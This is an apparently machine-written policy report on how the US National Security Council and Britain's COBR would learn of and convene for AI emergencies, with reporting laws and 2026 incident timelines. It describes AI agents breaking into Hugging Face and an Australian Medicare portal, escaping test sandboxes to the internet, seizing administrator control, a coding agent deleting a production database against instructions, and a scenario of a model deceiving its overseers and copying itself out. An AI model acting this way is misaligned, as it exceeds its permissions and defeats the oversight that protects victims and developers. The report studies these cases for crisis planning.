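# National Security Councils, COBR and AI Emergencies

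## The two crisis bodies and what counts as an AI emergency

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a standing forum where the heads of government departments meet in a crisis. In the US it is the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for national security decisions, supported by committees and White House staff. In the UK it is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. COBR is the Cabinet committee, and the response structure behind it, that coordinates central government in the acute phase of a crisis. Both governments may one day have to use these bodies for an AI emergency, meaning an event that threatens serious harm through an AI system's actions, misuse or theft and requires government decisions within hours or days.

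### The National Security Council

Congress created the NSC through the National Security Act of 1947. Franklin Roosevelt had run much of his wartime foreign policy informally, through White House aides and military advisers, and Harry Truman worked similarly after 1945. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the apparent disorder worried members of Congress and the secretaries of state, war and the navy, who wanted a permanent council to get intelligence to the President and help him coordinate decisions. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Security Council*, describes the aim as integrating domestic, foreign and military policy and getting the armed services and civilian departments to work together.

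The council's legal powers are limited. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, gives it four functions, all subject to the President's direction. It advises him on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy, assesses the country's commitments and risks against its military power, and makes recommendations on matters that several departments share. Its fourth function is to coordinate the handling of malign foreign influence operations "without assuming operational authority". Because the statute gives the NSC no other coordinating function, on its face it lets the council only advise on most AI emergencies.

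Its wider role comes from the President. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (Trump, 2025), issued on the first day of Trump's second term, made the NSC his principal means of coordinating the departments on national and homeland security. Two committees do most of its work without him. The Principals Committee brings together the department heads, and RAND's AI crisis exercises simulate one of its meetings. The Deputies Committee brings together their deputies, who prepare issues for decision, settle some themselves and check that departments carry out others' decisions. The principals can set priorities and issue guidance on matters that do not need the President's attention, but only if all those voting agree. A single formal objection sends the matter up to the NSC. Department heads can also decide any matter that a statute or the President has already assigned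 to them.

The NSC advises, its committees and staff coordinate, and the President or a department head with the legal power to do so decides. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the NSC as primarily advisory and says the President has the final say on the gravest questions. This system depends heavily on the people who run it. Curlee (2026) argues in *The Purge* that the mass removal of NSC staff in 2025 broke the coordinating system altogether.

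### COBR

COBR has no founding act. Accounts usually trace it to the early 1970s, when the miners' strike of 1972 caused power cuts and Edward Heath's government found that it lacked a good central system for dealing with the effects. Its current working rules are in the UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), a framework for crisis management in central government. The Cabinet Office first issued the framework in 2010 and rewrote it in April 2025.

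People use "COBR" to mean the meetings themselves or the arrangements around them, such as the secretariat, the daily schedule of meetings and the shared picture of the facts. It can also mean the COBR Unit, a permanent team in the Cabinet Office that keeps watch around the clock.

A ministerial meeting of COBR is constitutionally a meeting of a Cabinet committee. No statute establishes it. The Prime Minister decides which Cabinet committees exist, with advice from the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. COBR can meet at the level of officials, as COBR(O), or ministers, as COBR(M), and officials normally meet first to work out what ministers will have to decide. Under the principle of collective responsibility, whatever the ministers agree binds every member of the government. COBR(M) can therefore make binding decisions, whereas the NSC's statute does not provide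 for the NSC to do so. These decisions create no new legal power over anyone outside government, so a minister still needs a law that allows them to give an order to a private company.

The Amber Book follows a principle of subsidiarity, under which decisions belong at the lowest appropriate level. Fire services, councils and hospitals deal with most emergencies. When an emergency outgrows them, the department responsible for planning for that risk, known as the lead government department, takes over the response, and COBR comes in for the most serious cases. This works well for a burst riverbank, which local services can deal with where it happens. A copied AI model isn't tied to one area, so an emergency involving one would probably begin with a department or at the centre, skipping the local tier, where British crisis management has most of its practice.

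### Three kinds of AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three possible AI emergencies to assess how well the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats. This method, called scenario analysis, checks existing arrangements against plausible events. In the first scenario, a powerful system becomes capable of escaping human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons.

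Broadened slightly, these give three kinds of case. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and the people responsible cannot readily stop it. The second is an AI-enabled attack that people direct, such as one using a pathogen or one against a hospital network. The third is the theft or sudden appearance of a dangerous capability that somebody could now use to do harm, though nobody has yet. The biological scenario of Wasil and colleagues fits both the second and the third. A capability appears when users discover how to get around the safeguards, and the case becomes an attack when one of them builds the weapon.

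In the loss-of-control scenario, an AI company has a model that makes its research two or three times faster, and then a successor that makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the successor is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and that it can find weaknesses in the software that contains it. The safety teams fear that it may soon copy itself to an outside data centre. The company puts the model to work anyway because it also fears a less careful competitor. The model behaves like a helpful assistant most of the time, but the evaluators do not believe they could tell if that behaviour were a deception. Nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, so a crisis committee would have little visible reason to meet, even though its decisions would matter most at this stage.

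Wasil and colleagues claim only that these scenarios are plausible. The scenarios draw on five assumptions, including that AI progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They concede that some of the threats become considerably less likely if all five are false. This weakens the first case more than the others, because neither theft nor a terrorist's use of a capable model depends on runaway AI research.

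These cases can overlap. A House of Lords Library briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026 distinguished passive from active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising proper oversight because decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust the machine too much. In active loss of control, the system undermines oversight. Active loss of control can be deliberate, if someone builds a system to be hard to stop. That would be both an attack and a loss of control, and the first officials to hear of it might not know which they were dealing with. The briefing also recorded expert agreement that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but it was written before OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026.

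Governments differ in how far their emergency planning documents cover AI. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US National Preparedness Report did not include AI risk.

### Degrees of loss of control

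Published definitions disagree about how hard a system must be to stop before control counts as lost. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that the UK government commissioned, defines loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compare two other definitions. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost once people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition in the International AI Safety Report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

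A coding system wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident meets a broad reading of the European definition but not the other definition, because people regained control easily. A government that convened whenever the European definition was met would be calling in ministers over software faults. If it waited until the other definition was met, it might convene after its useful options had gone.

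Stix and colleagues answer with three degrees. Deviation covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction. To get there they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 whose outcome was concrete enough to price. They then placed each on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. Estimated economic cost stands in for both, on a logarithmic scale where $550 trillion scores 100:

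score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which works out to about 62. This is the loss at which a 2011 US risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

The picture is less informative than it looks because the researchers, lacking better data, used the same cost estimate on both axes. It therefore has no separate measure of persistence, which a crisis committee would badly want to know about. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so none of them is a Deviation. Four end in human extinction, and the remaining eight are Bounded. An NSC or a COBR has a role only in this middle band, because a Deviation is a matter for the company and perhaps a regulator, and a Strict loss of control leaves no government to convene.

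Any such scale is also hard to use during an incident, because people add up the cost afterwards. At a first meeting, the same fragmentary report could indicate the start of a Deviation or of something far worse, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher (2026) comes closer to what a committee could use. He separates cases where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and accidental loss of control from adversarial. Investigators might make some early progress on at least the second distinction.

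### Rising tides and rapid onsets

The Amber Book applies to every kind of hazard, and two of its distinctions help to place the AI cases. One is how much warning a crisis gives. A rising-tide crisis builds over days, weeks or months, like a disease outbreak abroad or a storm that the Met Office forecasts a week ahead. A rapid-onset crisis comes with little or no notice, such as a cyberattack on the health and social care system.

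The other distinction is between the acute and enduring phases of a crisis. In the acute phase, the facts are uncertain, demands increase and ministers must act urgently to regain control. The enduring phase begins once the situation has stabilised and is under some interim control, though the damage continues. COBR is for the acute phase. For a long aftermath, the Prime Minister can set up other Cabinet committees, as Boris Johnson did during the COVID-19 pandemic with one for strategy and another for operations. The Amber Book uses the term "rolling crises" for those that move back and forth between the two phases.

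An AI-enabled attack is the easiest to classify. It is a rapid-onset crisis with a familiar acute phase, at least when the target is a computer network. Ministers could learn of a biological attack more slowly, because it may first appear as an unexplained cluster of illness. In either case, if the model the attackers used is still available to others, more attacks may follow, making the crisis a rolling one.

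Loss of control should be a rising tide emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expects it to emerge gradually rather than all at once, and in the scenario above the warning signs accumulate inside the company over successive models. But the government can use that lead time only if it knows about the signs. Forecasters routinely tell it about storms, whereas the people who see the warning signs in the scenario work for a firm with commercial reasons to carry on. The same event could be a rising tide for those employees and a rapid onset for the Cabinet Office. Its acute phase lasts until someone stops or contains the system. If copies survive somewhere, what looks like the enduring phase may only be a pause in the acute one.

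Theft fits these categories worst, because the act is rapid-onset but the danger is rising-tide. The theft may take hours and be over before anyone notices, while the harm follows at some unknown point. The acute phase is short and covers the time in which investigators might still trace or block the copy. The enduring phase is very long, because a government cannot count on recovering every copy of a file. The sudden appearance of a capability is similar, except that there may be no culprit to pursue. British doctrine allows for such cases. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines emergencies to include events that may cause serious damage to human welfare, and the Amber Book says that central government may have to respond before any harm has occurred.

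### What sets these cases apart

Public servants are usually among the first to see what has happened in a flood or a bombing, but in an AI emergency a private firm would hold much of the evidence, including the test results, the activity logs and the model itself. Somani and colleagues note that detection depends on evaluations before release and monitoring by the developers, with limited independent checking. There may be no one monitoring models whose weights anyone can download.

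The cause may also stay unclear for days. Models can behave differently in tests than in use, so investigators who recreate the conditions may not reproduce the behaviour. Cyber incidents already present some of these difficulties. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) notes that the early stages of a significant incident are hard to tell from an everyday one, and that many different parties have to work together. In an AI emergency, ministers may not even know whether there is a human adversary. If they think they face a hostile state, they will turn to diplomacy and intelligence, which have no effect on a malfunctioning system.

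An AI system that is still running could keep acting throughout a two-hour crisis meeting. Floods and infections can also worsen during a meeting, but hydrologists and epidemiologists have models of them, and neither looks for a way around countermeasures. Terrorists do, but at human speed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. These problems apply in full only to loss of control and to attacks in which an AI system does much of the work, because after a theft the thieves set the pace.

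How well the NSC and COBR can handle an AI emergency depends on whether they hear about it in time, whether the right people meet, whether those people understand the problem, and whether they can act on it, given that the system may be running on someone else's computers.

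## How word of an AI incident reaches the government

The first signs of an AI incident may exist only in a developer's logs, so the NSC and COBR depend on a chain of people to notice those signs, understand them and pass them on. Incidents at two AI companies in 2026 give some idea of how long that takes.

### The British routes

The UK government's Amber Book gives five usual ways for the Cabinet Office to learn of an incident:

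- the lead government department, or another department or agency, reports it;
- the National Security Watchkeepers, a Cabinet Office team on duty around the clock, send an alert;
- events cross a threshold that officials agreed beforehand and wrote into a response plan;
- local responders report it directly;
- staff see it in the news or another open source.

Lead departments are supposed to monitor their own risks, set criteria for escalating them, and warn the Cabinet Office when one seems to be materialising. The Cabinet Office then judges whether the incident is a rising tide or a rapid onset, which determines how fast the next steps happen. It asks departments for more information about the incident and, if it looks serious enough, tells ministers.

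Companies are not among the five. A developer that wanted to warn the British government would have to contact a department or an agency, perhaps the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, and rely on it to tell the Cabinet Office. How well the other routes work depends on the kind of emergency. If criminals used an AI system against a hospital network, the hospital would report it and the usual emergency response would begin, but nobody at local level would notice the theft of a model's weights. Thresholds help only if someone is measuring the right thing, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for loss of control. A department cannot monitor a firm's internal tests unless the firm lets it. The Watchkeepers monitor open sources, so they are likely to learn of a private incident when the public does.

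### The American routes

In the US, word can reach the NSC staff through the White House Situation Room, the cyber and intelligence agencies, or a call from a company to someone it knows in the administration. Duty officers in the Situation Room read intelligence reports, military messages and the news around the clock, and alert senior officials when something looks serious. But a model misbehaving inside a company's test environment may not appear in any of these sources.

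A company that finds intruders in its network would normally tell the FBI, which investigates, or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps victims recover. This route depends on a victim noticing something, so it works better for an attack than for a loss of control that is still confined to the developer's own computers, which only the developer could report.

A direct call from the company is the fastest route but the least dependable, because the company decides whether, when and whom to call. It may call someone outside the crisis system, such as a technology adviser or someone at a testing agency, who would then have to recognise the news as a national security matter and pass it on.

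### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but did not know who was responsible.

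According to OpenAI's technical report, the company first contacted the victim, Hugging Face, on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and its staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they compared notes with Hugging Face and realised that the two firms were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

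OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were the likely source. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI confirmed this to Hugging Face after roughly ten days, a day later than its own account implies.

It is less clear when the government found out. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. Neither gave a date for the first contact. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reports that a White House official told Reuters on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser,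 had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The White House therefore knew within 12 days of the start of the attack and within three days of OpenAI making the connection. The briefing does not show that anyone had told the NSC's crisis staff.

From 16 to 20 July, anyone in government following the case knew that an AI agent had attacked an important company, but not whose agent it was. A hostile state would have been a reasonable suspect. If the attack had been serious enough for a Principals Committee meeting, the department heads could have spent four days preparing a response to the wrong adversary, while the firm able to stop the agents did not know it was involved.

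The danger continued after the announcement. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity inside the research systems. Responders traced it to a test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a system failed, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* opens with the company's concession that some of these signals could have triggered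 an earlier response.

On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw that the agents had exploited. Security teams have long had a routine for telling suppliers about faulty products, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable routine for what the agents had done. The company says that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other, and that such behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI is now writing severity levels that will require staff to escalate such behaviour, and deciding who has the authority to stop a test. Its plan covers notifying affected parties, which need not include a government.

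### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An earlier incident took much longer to come out. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates this to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, gives the Australian date, 19 June, as it was already early morning there.

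After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed past training and testing, and it had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox that the public can use to report security flaws.

The next nine days show how a true report can move slowly through a competent bureaucracy:

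| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | After the weekend, they begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, rate the incident "low" in impact, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
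| 16 September | The Directorate contacts OpenAI |
| 17 September | Services Australia briefs the responsible minister's advisers; the Directorate helps to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later |
| 18 September | The minister meets the agency |
| 19 September | The offices of the Prime Minister and other ministers, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learn of the incident |

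The AI Safety Institute, Australia's specialist body, became involved because an adviser in the minister's office texted the agency's head of cybersecurity to ask whether anyone had informed the institute. He replied that nobody had, because his team had concentrated on confirming and fixing the problem. The adviser suggested informing the institute soon, since people would ask when it had been told.

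Services Australia treated the email as the tip about a faulty website that it appeared to be, and on that reading its handling was not unreasonable. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. But the agency's impact rating did not account for the more alarming fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone intending it to. A crisis body that receives reports only above a certain level of damage would miss this sort of case, even though the next agent to do the same thing might break into a system where it could do more damage.

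The table below compares the two cases. The last row shows the time from the first day of the incident to the first known briefing at the top of government.

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of incident until developer knew | 9 days | up to 54 days |
| Developer knew until victim heard | same day | at least 29 days |
| Victim heard until top of government heard | at most 3 days | 9 days |
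| Total | at most 12 days | 92 days |

In the Medicare case, the government accounted for only a tenth of the total delay. For more than half of the time, nobody seems to have known that there was anything to report. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He said the 29-day delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and accepted that it would have been better to inform people "even with partial information".

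Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a similar experience. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The oldest breach was therefore between 91 and 120 days old when it was made public. That period includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the breach and the time it then took to disclose it. A government would want to know the length of each delay, because they have different remedies. At the inquiry, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

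### What the law requires

Three sets of rules set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents, or will soon. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report promptly, and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it.

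| Law | Deadline | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | a "critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | a critical safety incident, defined much as in California | a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
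| EU AI Act and code | "without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | a "serious incident" | the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. In California, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

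Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or Services Australia, and neither incident came near the catastrophic level, so they could be reportable only under the deception clause. A lawyer could argue that the agents which attacked Hugging Face had subverted OpenAI's controls, and that the test was meant to measure hacking, not deceit. Another could reply that getting past a network restriction isn't deception. If the clause applied, and 20 July counts as the date of discovery, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the incident, which it announced publicly on 21 July. The Medicare incident probably wasn't reportable at all. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone isn't reportable under California's theft clause either, although that is when investigators would have the best chance of tracing the copy.

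The European code is better suited to such cases because it covers cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. Its five-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 25 July. But it is doubtful how far its duties extend to a research model that a company has never released.

None of these laws requires anyone to report to the NSC or COBR. California's emergency office may share what it receives with the federal government but does not have to. New York's reports go to a financial regulator. A report to the AI Office would reach London only if someone in Brussels or a national capital passed it on. SB 53's 24-hour rule comes closest, since a developer could satisfy it by calling the FBI, but it applies only once lives are in imminent danger. No US federal statute or British law puts an equivalent duty on AI developers. Australia's government is considering mandatory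 reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them.

### Defining incidents in advance

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US national system with a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. If the developer later discovered somebody using the model to learn how to attack an electricity substation, the claim would look false and the developer would have to report the incident.

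The developer would notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident, through a telephone line or inbox monitored at all hours. The first report would briefly describe what happened, what effects it had, and what the developer has done about it. The agency would coordinate containment if necessary. Afterwards it could examine the model and the developer's records to find the cause, and could require every relevant developer to fix the weakness.

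Ortega takes the design from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, on the grounds that the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months, as the worst AI incidents might. American nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report within 24 hours of an organism escaping containment. These regimes also cover near misses. In 2024 a nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

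The analogy is stronger evidence that reporting within 24 hours is feasible than that developers will know what to report. A containment facility either works or it doesn't, but developers have to judge whether an odd transcript weakens a claim about a model's behaviour, and Ortega leaves open how much evidence should be enough. Still, the proposal lets developers make much of that judgement before release, when they are under less pressure. The main alternative Ortega considers, from the OECD, counts any event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, so employees would have to decide what is plausible during the incident.

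One objection is that the agency would receive too many reports to handle. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Ortega replies that only events bearing on a national security claim count, which excludes most of what goes wrong with AI products. But this gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would make more events reportable, bringing back some of the volume that the definition was meant to avoid. That seems acceptable if the agency passes on to the NSC only the reports that may need a decision within hours or days, and if it has enough people to sort them, without which it would become another inbox checked once a day.

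Commercial secrecy is another worry. A first report might reveal an unreleased model or a weakness that rivals and criminals could use, and the later investigation would examine the developer's most valuable property. Ortega doesn't deal with this at length, but keeping the first report short helps, and confidentiality can remove much of the remaining risk. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public records law. If Kwon's explanation is right, secrecy does not seem to have been the main cause of delay in the Medicare case. Officials also wanted some secrecy. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

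The hardest objection to answer is that a developer cannot report what it hasn't noticed. If a 24-hour rule had applied in the Medicare case, with the clock starting on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 28 days sooner, but the 54 days before that would have been unaffected. Ortega leaves aside how actively developers should search for incidents, but suggests that consumers and firms building on a model might also be able to report them. The Hugging Face case supports this, since the victim went public four days before the developer understood its own part. In the Medicare case, however, Services Australia had noticed nothing. Developers therefore need a duty to search for incidents as well as a duty to report them. OpenAI's search of its own records now uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, which smaller developers could not easily match.

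The value of a reporting deadline also depends on whose knowledge counts as discovery. Suppose OpenAI had been bound by a written claim that its test environment kept agents off the internet, and had to report any evidence against that claim within 24 hours. What the internal team saw around 26 May would have contradicted the claim. If an observation by a few researchers counted as discovery by the company, a report would have been due by 27 May, giving the government 45 days' warning of the July attack. If the deadline ran from when senior staff understood the evidence, the report would have come in July. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, so the 24-hour limit would have gained very little.

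As written, Ortega's proposal would have missed all of this, because it covers only models that developers have released to the public. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, and an unreleased model carried out most of it. Ortega notes that developers could also write national security cases for models they use internally, and that extension looks essential after the events of 2026. The proposal also leaves open how the rules would apply to models whose weights anyone can download. The first report of an incident involving one of those models would probably still come from a victim, a security researcher or an intelligence agency.

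## Who decides to convene, and at what threshold

In Britain, the Prime Minister's Office uses published guidelines to decide whether a report that reaches the centre of government warrants a crisis meeting. In the United States, the President's National Security Advisor can call the department heads together at his own discretion, and a separate directive on cyber incidents sets a graded scale with a formal trigger. Neither country wrote these rules with AI in mind.

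### The British ladder

The UK government's Amber Book gives guiding thresholds for each of its three tiers of response.

| Tier | Who leads | Guiding thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Local response | Emergency services, councils, NHS bodies and other local responders | Low-level, local consequences; few sectors involved; little or no disruption outside the area; minimal risk to the UK's reputation |
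| Lead-department response | The lead government department | Severe effects on one sector or some effects on several, perhaps nationwide; more than local bodies can manage without central help; some disruption outside the area; some media and public interest |
| COBR response | The Cabinet Office coordinates | Nationwide consequences that cascade across sectors or borders; significant disruption to everyday life; more than the lead department has the capacity or levers to coordinate; a rare or unique event unlike anything in existing plans; high parliamentary, media and public interest |

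The Amber Book asks officials to weigh four characteristics of an incident: impact, complexity, outside scrutiny and context. It does not specify how many an incident must meet. Complexity includes novelty and uncertainty, and the book's example is a new virus whose spread nobody yet understands. Context includes whether somebody caused the event on purpose. Evidence that a hostile state was interfering in a general election, for instance, could take a case straight to central government. A foreign state's theft of a powerful AI model might well do the same. If a model escaped control through a fault, officials would have to justify escalation on grounds of complexity, which is harder to demonstrate quickly.

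The Cabinet Office makes the first assessment. It considers whether the event involves or threatens serious harm to people, the environment or critical services, how many departments have an interest, whether the lead department can cope, how much attention the event is attracting, and its implications for British interests abroad. The lead department may ask for COBR, or the Cabinet Office may conclude on its own that the event meets the threshold. Both then advise the Prime Minister's Office, which decides. If it agrees to a meeting, the Cabinet Office settles the time, agenda and attendance with the chair and sends out a calling notice. Otherwise, the lead department continues to manage the response and the Cabinet Office monitors the situation.

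There is no presumption in favour of activating COBR. In cases of doubt, however, the Amber Book advises that it is generally better to activate, even if the Cabinet Office stands the arrangements down soon afterwards. That seems right for AI emergencies, where doubt is normal on the first day. But the rule helps only after somebody at the centre has recognised a report as a possible crisis. Activation also pulls senior people and whole departments away from other work. Developers now report dozens of misaligned agents, and a Cabinet Office that treated each report as a case of doubt would soon stop taking the rule seriously.

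The government has options short of convening COBR. The Cabinet Office tracks risks that show signs of causing significant disruption within the next six weeks. For these it can demand regular reports from the lead department, brief the Prime Minister's Office, run a short exercise, or call together senior officials or a group of ministers without forming a Cabinet committee. A worrying test result at an AI company could be handled this way first and escalated to COBR if needed.

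### CrowdStrike and the Department for Work and Pensions

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of how the government applies its thresholds to computer failures. A faulty update from the security company crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, disrupting doctors' surgeries, airlines and broadcasters in Britain. Officials covering the affected sectors met to keep ministers informed, a Downing Street spokesman said, according to the Greek news site Real.gr. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, did not convene COBR. Asked why, the spokesman pointed to a visit that morning by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and said there were no plans at that point for a COBR meeting with ministers.

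The outage looked like a strong candidate for COBR(M) because its effects were nationwide, crossed sectors and borders, and led the news. The spokesman's answer suggests that a full diary contributed to the decision not to convene, but a better reason is that ministers had little to decide. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update within hours, nobody was attacking anything, and the remaining work was restarting and repairing machines one at a time. COBR(M) exists to reach collective agreement quickly, and even a very large crisis may not require any. By contrast, when the WannaCry ransomware forced hospitals to turn patients away in May 2017, Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, chaired COBR within about a day.

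The November 2026 incident at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was narrower and hostile. Staff noticed unusual activity on Thursday 26 November. The department, which pays state pensions and benefits to millions of people, then took down almost all its public-facing services, as LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems* reported the next day. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, called it a serious cyber incident but could not yet say what had caused it. On Saturday the department confirmed a deliberate attack, according to *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026). Payments continued as normal, and officials found no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal data or targeted other departments.

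AI was not part of the public account until Monday 30 November, when Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told a committee of senior MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack enabled by AI tools. Later in the same answer he said that the government was confirming it. Downing Street was more cautious that day, saying that the evidence "suggested" AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Nobody in government has said publicly whether people directed the attack with AI assistance or an AI agent carried it out by itself.

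It is unclear from the public record whether COBR met. Burnham said that the government had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action, according to Vanguard (2026), but neither that report nor LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* mentions COBR in its account of his evidence. Martin (2026) reported in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* that the department named the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre as the bodies helping it. Governments usually make it known when ministers meet in COBR, since part of the purpose is to be seen responding, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence that ministers did not meet. It is hardly evidence about whether officials met, because they can meet as COBR(O) without any announcement.

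Measured against the thresholds, the DWP attack was a mixed case:

| COBR threshold | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | DWP, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide consequences | Yes | Yes, for people who needed online services |
| Cascading effects across sectors or borders | Yes | None reported |
| Significant disruption to everyday life | Yes | Partly; payments continued |
| More than the lead department could coordinate | Unclear; many departments had an interest | Apparently not |
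| Rare event unlike existing plans | Largely | No, on Burnham's account of a rehearsed plan |
| High public and political interest | Yes | Yes |

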